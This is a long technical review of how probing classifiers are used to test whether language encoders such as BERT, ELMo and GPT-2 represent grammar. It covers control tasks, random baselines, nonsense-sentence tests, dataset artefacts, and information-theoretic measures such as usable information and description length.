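Coreference probing got different results in the two studies. With the linear probe, ELMo's two contextual layers scored 71.3 and 68.5, both below the 72.9 of its context-free input layer, and Liu and colleagues concluded that encoders captured little about coreference. With edge probing, ELMo gained 8.7 points on the same kind of task. The edge probe is more powerful, but the studies also chose their non-coreferent pairs differently, so the probe may not explain the whole discrepancy.

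The choice of layer can matter as much as the probe. In identifying conjuncts, the linear probe scores 47.8 at layer 17 of BERT-large, the best layer, but only 34.4 at the last layer. For BERT-base, it scores 43.9 at the best layer and 39.3 at the last. Probing only the last layers would therefore have ranked BERT-base above BERT-large, even though BERT-large scores higher when each model is probed at its best layer.

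### Does BERT work through grammar in order?

Because properties peak at different layers, researchers have asked whether the peaks follow a pattern. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, answered this with two measures based on edge probing. The first uses the weights with which a trained probe mixes the layers, and takes the average layer number under those weights. For the second, they trained a series of probes, starting with the input vectors and adding one layer at a time. If Δ_ℓ is the rise in the score when layer ℓ joins, then

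expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

where both sums start at layer 1. If layer 1 adds 10 points and layers 2 and 3 add 5 each, the expected layer is (10 + 10 + 15) / 20 = 1.75.

On both measures, part of speech came earliest in BERT-large, followed by phrases, dependency relations, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. Older language software ran its components in much the same order, with each using the output of the one before it, which explains the paper's title.

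The measures put the tasks in the same order but at different layers. Most of the rise in scores came in the first seven layers, while the mixing weights were concentrated between layers 9 and 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that easy examples can be solved early from shallow clues. For part of speech, 89% of the tags were right before the encoder had added any context. An early expected layer may therefore mean only that a task has many easy examples. For proto-roles and real-world relations, the mixing weights were spread almost evenly over the layers, so these tasks have no clear place in the order.

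Individual sentences often depart from the average order. In *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, probes restricted to the lower layers label *toronto* as a place. With access to higher layers, the probes identify Toronto as what "he" smoked, and then the label changes to an organisation, here a sports team. A strict pipeline would have fixed the entity type before the semantic role.

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, questioned whether the linguists' categories fit at all. They predicted 68 features of whole sentences, such as the depth of the syntax tree or the proportion of determiners, from one BERT-base vector per sentence. The average rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.69, compared with 0.38 when predicting from sentence length alone. For features of tree structure, the correlation was 0.78 with BERT and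 0.70 with sentence length alone, so length could account for most of the apparent success on those features.

They then grouped the features by how their scores changed across the 12 layers. If BERT handled one linguistic level after another, features from the same level should have been grouped together. Instead, one cluster combined sentence length, tree depth, pronouns and subjects. This is weaker evidence against an ordered sequence than it may seem, because the grouping compares the scores themselves. Two features may be grouped together because both are easy to predict at every layer, even if their scores peak at different layers. Counting the determiners in a sentence is also a different task from identifying one.

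The order remained in dispute. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the pattern in 2022 and argued that depth alone does not explain it, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025).

### One sentence, several annotations

Linguists disagree about the structures that probes are supposed to find. In the annotation scheme Universal Dependencies, the head of *on the table* is *table*, while in a variant called SUD it is *on*. Hewitt and Manning preferred to predict distances partly because this makes their probe less dependent on such decisions, though it doesn't remove the dependence. Li reports that Kulmizev and colleagues, in 2020, ran the structural probe on BERT and ELMo with both schemes and got better results with Universal Dependencies in most languages. The encoders and the probe design were the same, so the results differed only because the definition of a correct tree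 had changed.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, examined this effect for semantic roles in a multilingual version of BERT-base, using sentences annotated under three schemes. In *The traveler bought the souvenir*, the traveler is "Arg0" in PropBank, whose numbered roles stay close to syntax. In VerbNet, the traveler is an "Agent", a role shared by many verbs, and in FrameNet a "Buyer", a role specific to commercial purchases.

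| Scheme | Labels, English | Accuracy, English | Labels, German | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

For English, the choice of semantic role scheme has little effect on accuracy but a large effect on which layers the probe uses. Kuznetsov and Gurevych learned separate layer weights for the verb and the participant. For the participant, the probes relied mostly on the same layers as a dependency probe under all three schemes. For the verb, the PropBank probe again used those layers, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers that record which word it is. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings. Researchers using only PropBank might have concluded that semantic roles in general are encoded in the same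 layers as syntax.

The German PropBank probe behaved like the FrameNet one. Its labels come from a FrameNet-style corpus that annotators had partly converted by machine, so a scheme with the same name can give different results in another language.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the lower German scores to scarce training data, since the German corpus had 5,500 labelled participants and the English one had 23,900. The German schemes also have more labels, which must account for some of the difference. The lower scores are therefore poor evidence that the encoder captures German roles less well.

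In the same study, Kuznetsov and Gurevych revisited proto-roles, where edge probing had found only small gains. They trained a separate probe for each of eleven properties and found that some, such as whether a participant is sentient, were fairly easy to predict. They take this as evidence that BERT does encode proto-roles. But they give no scores for context-free vectors, and a word like *traveler* suggests a sentient being without any context.

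### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Li and Subramani probed 25 models for basic properties of words in six languages. The models had between 110 million and 8 billion parameters. Only three were encoders (BERT-base, BERT-large and the newer DeBERTa V3), and most of the others were decoders. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict each word's inflection, such as plural or the past tense shared by *walked* and *jumped*, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind forms like *walked* and *walks*.

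For English, linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of about 90% or more at almost every layer. Accuracy was similar for Chinese, German, French and Russian, and slightly lower for Turkish. These results confirm that probes can recover simple grammatical properties of words, and extend that finding to much larger models. They also qualify the idea that each property has its own place in the sequence of layers, because inflection stays easy to recover after it first appears. Results from 2019 already suggested this, since the linear probe's accuracy on part of speech varied only between 93.8% and 97.0% across the 12 layers of BERT-base.

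Accuracy on the lexeme started between 80% and 100% in English and declined with depth, most steeply in the encoders. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. A probe at a late layer may therefore fail to recover even the identity of a word, which is about the simplest information an encoder receives. Li and Subramani suggest that the models lose word identity as their vectors come to reflect context. They add that the lexeme task has far more possible answers than the inflection task, and that rare words cause most of the errors, so the gap in accuracy between the two tasks may partly reflect their difficulty.

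Li and Subramani also trained the same probes on random labels, one for each word form, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. For inflection the difference was 40 to 60 points. For the lexeme it was close to zero even in the early layers, which they interpret as a sign that the high accuracy there comes mostly from surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random label. A probe could do well on both tasks by memorising word forms, so one would expect a difference near zero even if the vectors identified every word perfectly.

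## Separating what the encoder encodes from what the probe learns

To credit a probe's success to the encoder, as in premise 2, we need to know how well the probe could have done by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to this problem, gives the example of a camera. We can train a network to label a camera's photographs, but nobody takes this as evidence that the camera has learned to classify images.

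### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang compare each linguistic task with a control task, which has arbitrary labels. For part of speech, the procedure is:

1. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for every word type, meaning every distinct word form in the corpus. Common tags come up more often, so the overall frequencies stay realistic.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If *souvenir* draws "past-tense verb", it counts as a past-tense verb everywhere.
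3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags, and score it on new sentences.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is called selectivity.

No encoder can have learned the random tags during pretraining. To predict them, the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. It can do this only for words that occurred in its training sentences, so control accuracy can be no higher than the share of such words plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

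Hewitt and Liang's second linguistic task is to find each word's head in the dependency tree. Its control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules for choosing the head: the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The table gives their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe scores a possible link by combining two words' vectors through a single matrix, and the multilayer probes have intermediate layers of 1,000 units.

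| Task | Probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One intermediate layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two intermediate layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Finding the head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding the head | One intermediate layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Finding the head | Two intermediate layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

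Adding an intermediate layer to the part-of-speech probe improves the real task by 0.1 points and the control task by over 21 points, so the extra capacity is used almost entirely for memorising. A linear probe doesn't remove the problem, because it also learns arbitrary tags for most words. For finding heads, larger probes do gain 3 to 5 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang think a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about trees, in which case part of that gain would reflect what the encoder encodes.

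Dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it seldom made multilayer probes more selective. Shrinking the intermediate layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. With one 10-unit layer, the part-of-speech probe still scored 97.2 while its control accuracy fell to 80.6, so most of the larger probe's capacity had been unnecessary for the real task.

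The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names like *Environmental Systems Co.*, the multilayer probe often tagged *Systems* as a plural proper noun. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. If so, its errors came from a distinction the probe had constructed, which premise 2 is meant to exclude.

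Belinkov points out that control tasks test memory for word types, and that it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Few sentences occur twice, so a probe that memorised a random label for each training sentence could not use those labels on new ones.

### Why untrained encoders score well

The other common check is the random baseline, in which the same probe runs on an encoder with untrained weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that an untrained LSTM scored only 3 points below their best trained one on part of speech and 8 points below on supertags.

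An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but it still mixes each word's vector with those of the surrounding words. Its random weights scramble the information about those words without destroying it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on enough annotated sentences could recover the neighbouring words and memorise which combinations go with which tags.

They tested this first by cutting the probe's training data to 1%. The best trained encoder lost 2 points on part-of-speech tagging and 9 on supertagging, while the untrained encoder fell below every trained one, and even below the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. They then trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained encoder beat all the trained ones. The trained encoders' advantage at tagging therefore can't come from encoding the neighbouring words more exactly.

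"Untrained" can mean different things, however. Zhang and Bowman randomised the whole network. Hewitt and Liang, like Hewitt and Manning before them, fed ELMo's trained input vectors into an untrained LSTM, so their baseline starts with whatever those vectors contain about each word. Beating a fully random network shows that training contributed something, while beating the LSTM baseline shows that it contributed something to the processing of context.

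### Ranking two layers

Control tasks and random baselines can change how we interpret small differences. Here are Hewitt and Liang's results for the linear part-of-speech probe on three sets of vectors.

| Vectors | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's input vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

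ELMo's first layer leads the second by 0.6 points in part-of-speech tagging accuracy, as several studies had reported, but the second layer leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang propose that the first layer, being closer to the input, makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for. Since most words have a usual part of speech, the probe can use the word's identity to guess the tag.

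With the multilayer probe, ELMo's second layer scores 97.0 and the untrained LSTM 97.1, but selectivity is 8.8 for ELMo's second layer and 1.6 for the untrained LSTM. The probe on ELMo's second layer therefore gets nearly the same score with much less access to word identity. Accuracy alone would suggest that this layer has learned nothing about part of speech.

The reversal does not always occur. When a bilinear probe predicts heads, the first layer has higher accuracy (89.7 to 84.5) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 to 6.2). Higher selectivity also does not mean that a layer encodes part of speech better. The second layer is more selective in the table because its control accuracy is lower, and a layer could have lower control accuracy simply because it retains less information about word identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* therefore treats the result as reopening the question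 of which layer is better.

One reply to worries about powerful probes is that they can still be used to compare encoders. If the same probe, trained on the same sentences, does better on one encoder than on another, something in the vectors must explain the difference, although wider vectors also give the probe more parameters. Belinkov notes that a few studies found similar rankings with simple and complex probes. This reasoning is sound but limited, because the ELMo layers show that the difference may come from word identity rather than the property under study.

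### Learning the task from neighbouring words

Researchers often give a probe one word's vector at a time, assuming it then can't learn how the word relates to others. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much a single vector reveals about the surrounding words. They gave a probe one word's BERT-base vector and had it predict which of 8,282 vocabulary words appeared at a fixed distance from that word.

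The probe identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, using the best layer for each. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. It was only 6% to 12% when the probe used BERT's input vectors, which contain no context. With ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was about 44% for both the next and previous words.

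These figures suggest another way a probe could pass a syntactic test. Given the vector for *the* in *The traveler lost the souvenir*, a probe could recover that the next word is *souvenir*. It could then learn from its training examples that *the* before a noun usually depends on that noun. The probe would then have learned the grammar itself, needing only the identities of two adjacent words from the encoder. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in vectors should first rule it out.

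The usual checks don't rule out the hypothesis that the encoder only records neighbouring words and the probe learns the task from them. Control tasks measure how well a probe memorises single words, and ignore their neighbours. Context-free vectors carry no information about neighbours, so an encoder could outperform them just by recording the surrounding words. An untrained encoder does carry that information, so it is a better test. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, an untrained LSTM preserved nearby words better than a trained one but was worse at tagging, which counts against the hypothesis for LSTMs. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained encoder might still store the context in a form more useful to the probe.

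That answer makes the hypothesis harder to refute but less damaging to the claim that encoders learn grammar, because if the more useful form groups words by their grammatical behaviour, the encoder has learned some grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann see a continuum between vectors with nothing useful in them and vectors from which one could read the structure directly. They show that a probe can recover neighbouring words, but not that syntactic probes succeed by doing so. Relations between distant words are hard to explain this way, since information about exact words fades within a few places. It may fade less than the figures suggest, though, because a probe that can't identify a neighbour might still recover a similar word.

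The results offer another explanation of why BERT's layers seem to follow the order of steps in traditional language software. The next word is easiest to recover at layer 3, and words two places away at layer 6. Part of speech depends mostly on a word and its immediate neighbours, while syntactic relations depend on a wider context, so probe accuracy on each task might peak at the layer where the context it needs is easiest to recover.

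Kunz and Kuhlmann also restricted the probe's training data and found that, with up to 1,024 examples, BERT's input vectors did better than layer 6 at naming the relation between two words. If the middle layers contained dependency relations in a readily usable form, their advantage over the input vectors should have been largest when the probe had few examples. Early in training, the probe seems to pick up easy cases such as *the* and its noun, for which it only has to recognise the words. Zhang and Bowman had seen the trained encoder's advantage grow as data shrank, but they compared it with an untrained encoder, so the effect of a small training set depends on the baseline.

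### Grammar without meaning

Syntactic probes might also rely on what words mean. In *I enjoyed your presentations very much*, a probe could link *enjoyed* to *presentations* because people enjoy presentations. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removes such clues by replacing words with invented ones that have the right grammatical endings, which turns this sentence into *I povicated your briticists very much*. These Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, have the same grammar as the originals and therefore the same correct tree.

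They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of the test sentences, using the large BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The other, the perceptron probe, computes distances in the same way, but it is trained to produce correct trees instead of correct distances. A probe that extracted only syntax should do equally well on both versions.

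With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links (UUAS) fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, though BERT still led a baseline of static word vectors with position information by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. Their baseline ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2's correlation dropped to 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

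The typical-tree baseline performs well because these probes have little to predict. Five words can form only 125 different trees if one ignores the direction and type of the links, and some of these trees are far more common than others. Including directions and the 36 relation types of Universal Dependencies raises the number to just over a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to use meaning even if the vectors also contained purely grammatical information. Testing this would require training the probe on nonsense sentences as well, and they didn't have enough invented words to do so. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) later provided a method for generating annotated nonsense sentences, along with collections in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and uses them to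 evaluate dependency probes.

An experiment without a probe suggests that the cause lies partly in the models themselves. After reading a sentence, people more readily expect another with the same structure, an effect called structural priming. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tests language models for this effect after nonsensical sentences such as *the iron threw the hero to the chocolate*. These sentences tended to make any following sentence more probable, whether or not it had the same structure. The study concludes that the models' encoding of structure is not fully independent of whether a sentence makes sense.

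### Test questions with memorable answers

Some of a probe's success comes from its dataset. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge-probing datasets for annotation artefacts, regularities that let a classifier succeed without the knowledge being tested. The main artefact was repetition between the training and test data. If *Google* appears in the training data only as an organisation, a probe can label it correctly in the test data by memorising that label.

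Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted the test items that a probe could answer this way and removed them. The table shows results for a linear probe on BERT-base and on an untrained copy of it. The scores on all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Task | Answerable from memory | BERT, all items | Untrained, all items | BERT, remaining items | Untrained, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
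| Part of speech | 97% | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Dependency relation | 62% | 86.6 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Type of named entity | 71% | 92.9 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Semantic role | 32% | 73.3 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Are two words linked? | 68% | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

Almost the whole part-of-speech test set could be answered from memory, and removing those items widened BERT's lead from 31 points to 59. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test sets largely explain why earlier studies found trained and untrained encoders so close. On this evidence, premise 2 is better supported than the raw scores suggested.

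The artefacts can't be the whole explanation, because BERT led by 31 points before the filtering. Zhang and Bowman's gap of 3 points came from a different kind of network and a more powerful probe. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra added an intermediate layer to their own part-of-speech probe, BERT's lead on the full test set shrank to 14 points. BERT's scores also dropped after the filtering, either because its probe had also relied partly on memory or because the remaining items are harder.

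The exception is deciding whether two words are linked, where BERT barely beats its untrained copy. The probe's design probably causes much of this. The probe is linear and receives the average of the two words' vectors, so it can only add up what each word contributes and can't check whether the two fit together. When the probe had an intermediate layer, BERT scored 86.7 on the remaining items and the untrained copy scored 80.1.

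### Probing without a classifier

One way to keep a probe's own learning out of the results is to use methods that learn no new parameters, several of which Belinkov describes. Some researchers build trees directly from the encoder's self-attention weights or from the distances between vectors, although the algorithm that turns these scores into a tree still contributes some of the structure. Others group the vectors into clusters and check whether the clusters match linguistic categories.

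Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, instead had the model predict the label itself. They gave GPT-2, a decoder with 117 million parameters, a sentence followed by the span to be labelled, and took the next token it predicted as the label. Written instructions worked poorly, so they trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, and kept the model's own weights frozen. They compared this method with ordinary probes on the pretrained model and on an untrained copy. Here are the results for part of speech, where always choosing the most common tag gives 12.6%.

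| Method | Real tags, pretrained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, pretrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

The two standard checks contradict each other here. The prefix does hardly better on the untrained model than choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. But it has the worst selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It also depends on the vectors, since it falls for all three methods when the model is untrained.

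Li and colleagues prefer the untrained model as a control, but its results are not decisive. A prefix works by steering the model's own computations, and an untrained model may have no useful computations to steer. On the pretrained model, the same prefix learned arbitrary tags for about three quarters of the words, so it can learn things that pretraining did not put there. They acknowledge that the prefix could be learning part of the task.

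The method also affects conclusions about which layers encode which properties. With a multilayer probe, Li and colleagues found roughly the familiar order in GPT-2, with part of speech earliest and coreference last. When they instead located the parts of the model that mattered for prompting, semantic roles came earliest and part of speech last.

### Random networks as explicit alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes the random baseline, arguing that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative account of how it could have arisen. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of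 comparisons at once. The paper argues that methods for interpreting neural networks produce similar false discoveries, since they find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

For probes, the basic version of the test has three steps. Train the probe on the real encoder and record its accuracy. Then reset the encoder's weights at random B times, training a new probe each time. Finally, compute

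p = (1 + number of random encoders that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means random encoders rarely match the real one. With 20 random encoders, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT-base with 100 random copies. In the first experiment, linear probes predicted from 1,000 sentences whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. In the second, the probes predicted part of speech in 500 sentences, and only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

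Neither result shows that the layers that failed the test lack the information. The paper explains that much part-of-speech information is already available from the individual words and survives random processing, so the test measures only what the trained layers add. The samples were also small, and for sentiment the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random copies.

Besides using a fully random network as the baseline, one can reset some of the layers, shuffle the labels, or use a copy from partway through training, and each tests something different. For example, keeping a trained network's input vectors and randomising everything after them shows what the network adds to those vectors. The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar, because a trained encoder's advantage over them may fit several incompatible explanations. One is the context-only hypothesis,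 under which an encoder that stored neighbouring words in a convenient form could beat every random network without representing any dependency links.

Control tasks remain standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is too strong, since selectivity rules out only the memorising of single words. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, chooses its controls to fit the suspected confound. It compares the probes with random labels and with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. For a syntactic probe, the equivalent of that classifier would be one that receives only the neighbouring words.

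## Information that is present and information that is easy to extract

Premise 3 is that an encoder's vectors hold the property in an organised, extractable form. The form matters because the amount of information can't distinguish BERT's vectors from the plain text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues this from a result in information theory.

### Why an encoder cannot add information

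Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy of a property z, written H(z), is the average uncertainty about its value. With 16 equally common parts of speech it would be 4 bits. In English text it is about 3.61, because some parts of speech are much more common than others. H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the vector h. Mutual information is the difference:

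I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

The data-processing inequality states that no fixed procedure f can increase this quantity:

I(z; f(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

Anyone who has x can compute f(x), so f(x) can't tell them anything new. The argument about BERT goes as follows:

1. To probe is to estimate the mutual information between a property and the vectors.
2. A probe's average cost in bits, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, can't fall below H(z | h). Every probe therefore gives a minimum for the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cost gives the best estimate. There is no reason to prefer a simple one.
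3. An encoder is a fixed procedure applied to a sentence, so its vectors contain at most as much information about grammar as the sentence does.
4. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. The inequality applies to this reverse step too, so the vectors contain at least as much information as the sentence.
5. The two amounts are therefore equal. Since nothing here depends on training, an untrained encoder that keeps all sentences distinct ties with BERT.

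The assumption that all sentences get distinct vectors is plausible, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. For decoders, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never receive the same final vector, whether the weights are random or trained. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found none with matching vectors. The proof relies on properties of decoders, so for BERT the assumption still rests on the informal argument from the number of possible vectors.

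Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered texts from the vectors. Their algorithm runs the model on candidates for the first token, keeps the one that reproduces the observed vector, and moves on to the next token. It reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vectors without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per text. They conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing.

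But this algorithm can run the model repeatedly, whereas a probe has only the vectors and some labelled examples. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the vectors already determine the answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. If even random networks preserve all the information in their input, we can't tell a good encoder from a bad one by checking whether the information is present.

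### Estimates in eleven languages

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also estimated mutual information for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors. Each estimate used the best of 50 trained probes, which had up to several layers. The table gives the remaining uncertainty, in bits, for four of the languages.

| Language | Part of speech: no vector | fastText | BERT | Dependency relation: no vector | fastText | BERT |
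|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 4.42 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency relations in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12% of the original uncertainty. The paper concludes that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. The English gain looks small as a share of the original uncertainty because fastText had already removed most of it. BERT removed 55% of the 1.00 bits that fastText left in English, but only 4% of what fastText left in Turkish.

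If every BERT vector is unique, it identifies its word, and one could look up that word's static vector. BERT must then contain at least as much information about part of speech as static vectors do. Yet in Finnish and Turkish, the probes estimated that it contains less. The paper attributes these lower estimates to probes that had too little training data to learn the mapping from BERT vectors to static ones. Even its strongest probes therefore measured only what they could extract from a limited number of examples.

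### Information for a limited reader

The paper grants that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and it calls for future work to define "ease of extraction" properly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had just proposed a definition that fits, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an enemy's encrypted messages. In the standard sense, these contain full information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the code.

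Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to V, the set of predictors that the reader is able to use:

usable information = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

H_V(z | h) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve when given h, and H_V(z) is the lowest without h. Usable information is the difference, H_V(z) − H_V(z | h). If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, usable information is the amount a linear probe could extract with unlimited training data.

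In the earlier example, a word is a noun exactly when the first two numbers in its vector have the same sign. If each number is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the other, then half the words are nouns. The vector contains one full bit about whether the word is a noun, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the next layer of the encoder multiplies the two numbers and stores the product, that product is positive for nouns and negative for other words. The layer adds no information in the standard sense, but it raises the information a linear probe can use from 0 bits to 1. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't apply to usable information, because processing can create it.

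This definition answers the argument that probing is pointless, since a trained encoder can differ from a random one in how much information a limited reader can use. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from samples if V isn't too complex, while mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. However, every result depends on the choice of V, and nothing in the theory makes linear probes the right choice. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same framework and notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

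### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Usable information is defined for unlimited training data, so it can't show whether a probe needed a hundred examples or a million. A measure called codelength accounts for this. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the encoder's vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

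Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, however. In the "online" version of the method, they solve this by training identical probes as they go:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe, from the same random starting point, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

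The total is

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs from the first block to the last but one. Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels with two possible values, such as singular and plural, and sends them in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The table compares two encoders, with invented costs.

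| Block | Probe trained on | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 300 labels | 100 labels | 300 × 0.5 = 150 bits | 300 × 0.9 = 270 bits |
| 600 labels | 400 labels | 600 × 0.2 = 120 bits | 600 × 0.5 = 300 bits |
| Total | | 370 bits | 670 bits |

Without the vectors, the message would take 1,000 bits. With encoder A, the probe needs 100 examples to give correct labels a typical probability of 71%, which corresponds to 0.5 bits per label. With encoder B, it needs 400 examples to reach the same probability. After training on all 1,000 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate, but the codelength would still be longer for encoder B because the property was harder to learn from its vectors.

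Voita and Titov also use a "variational" code, in which Alice sends the probe's parameters along with the labels, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. The two codes gave similar results in their experiments, which suggests that if a probe can learn from the vectors with few examples, a simple probe also works on them.

### Codelength on real and random labels

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task on ELMo and to its control task with random tags. The probe had two intermediate layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

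| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the input vectors, random tags have a longer codelength than real ones even though the probe predicts them more accurately, because it needs many examples to reach that accuracy. Accuracy alone would suggest that these vectors encode the random tags better. On the first contextual layer, the random tags take over five times as many bits as the real ones. The variational code, which removes units the probe doesn't need, shrank the two intermediate layers of that layer's probe to 55 and 35 units for real tags and to 272 and 260 for random ones.

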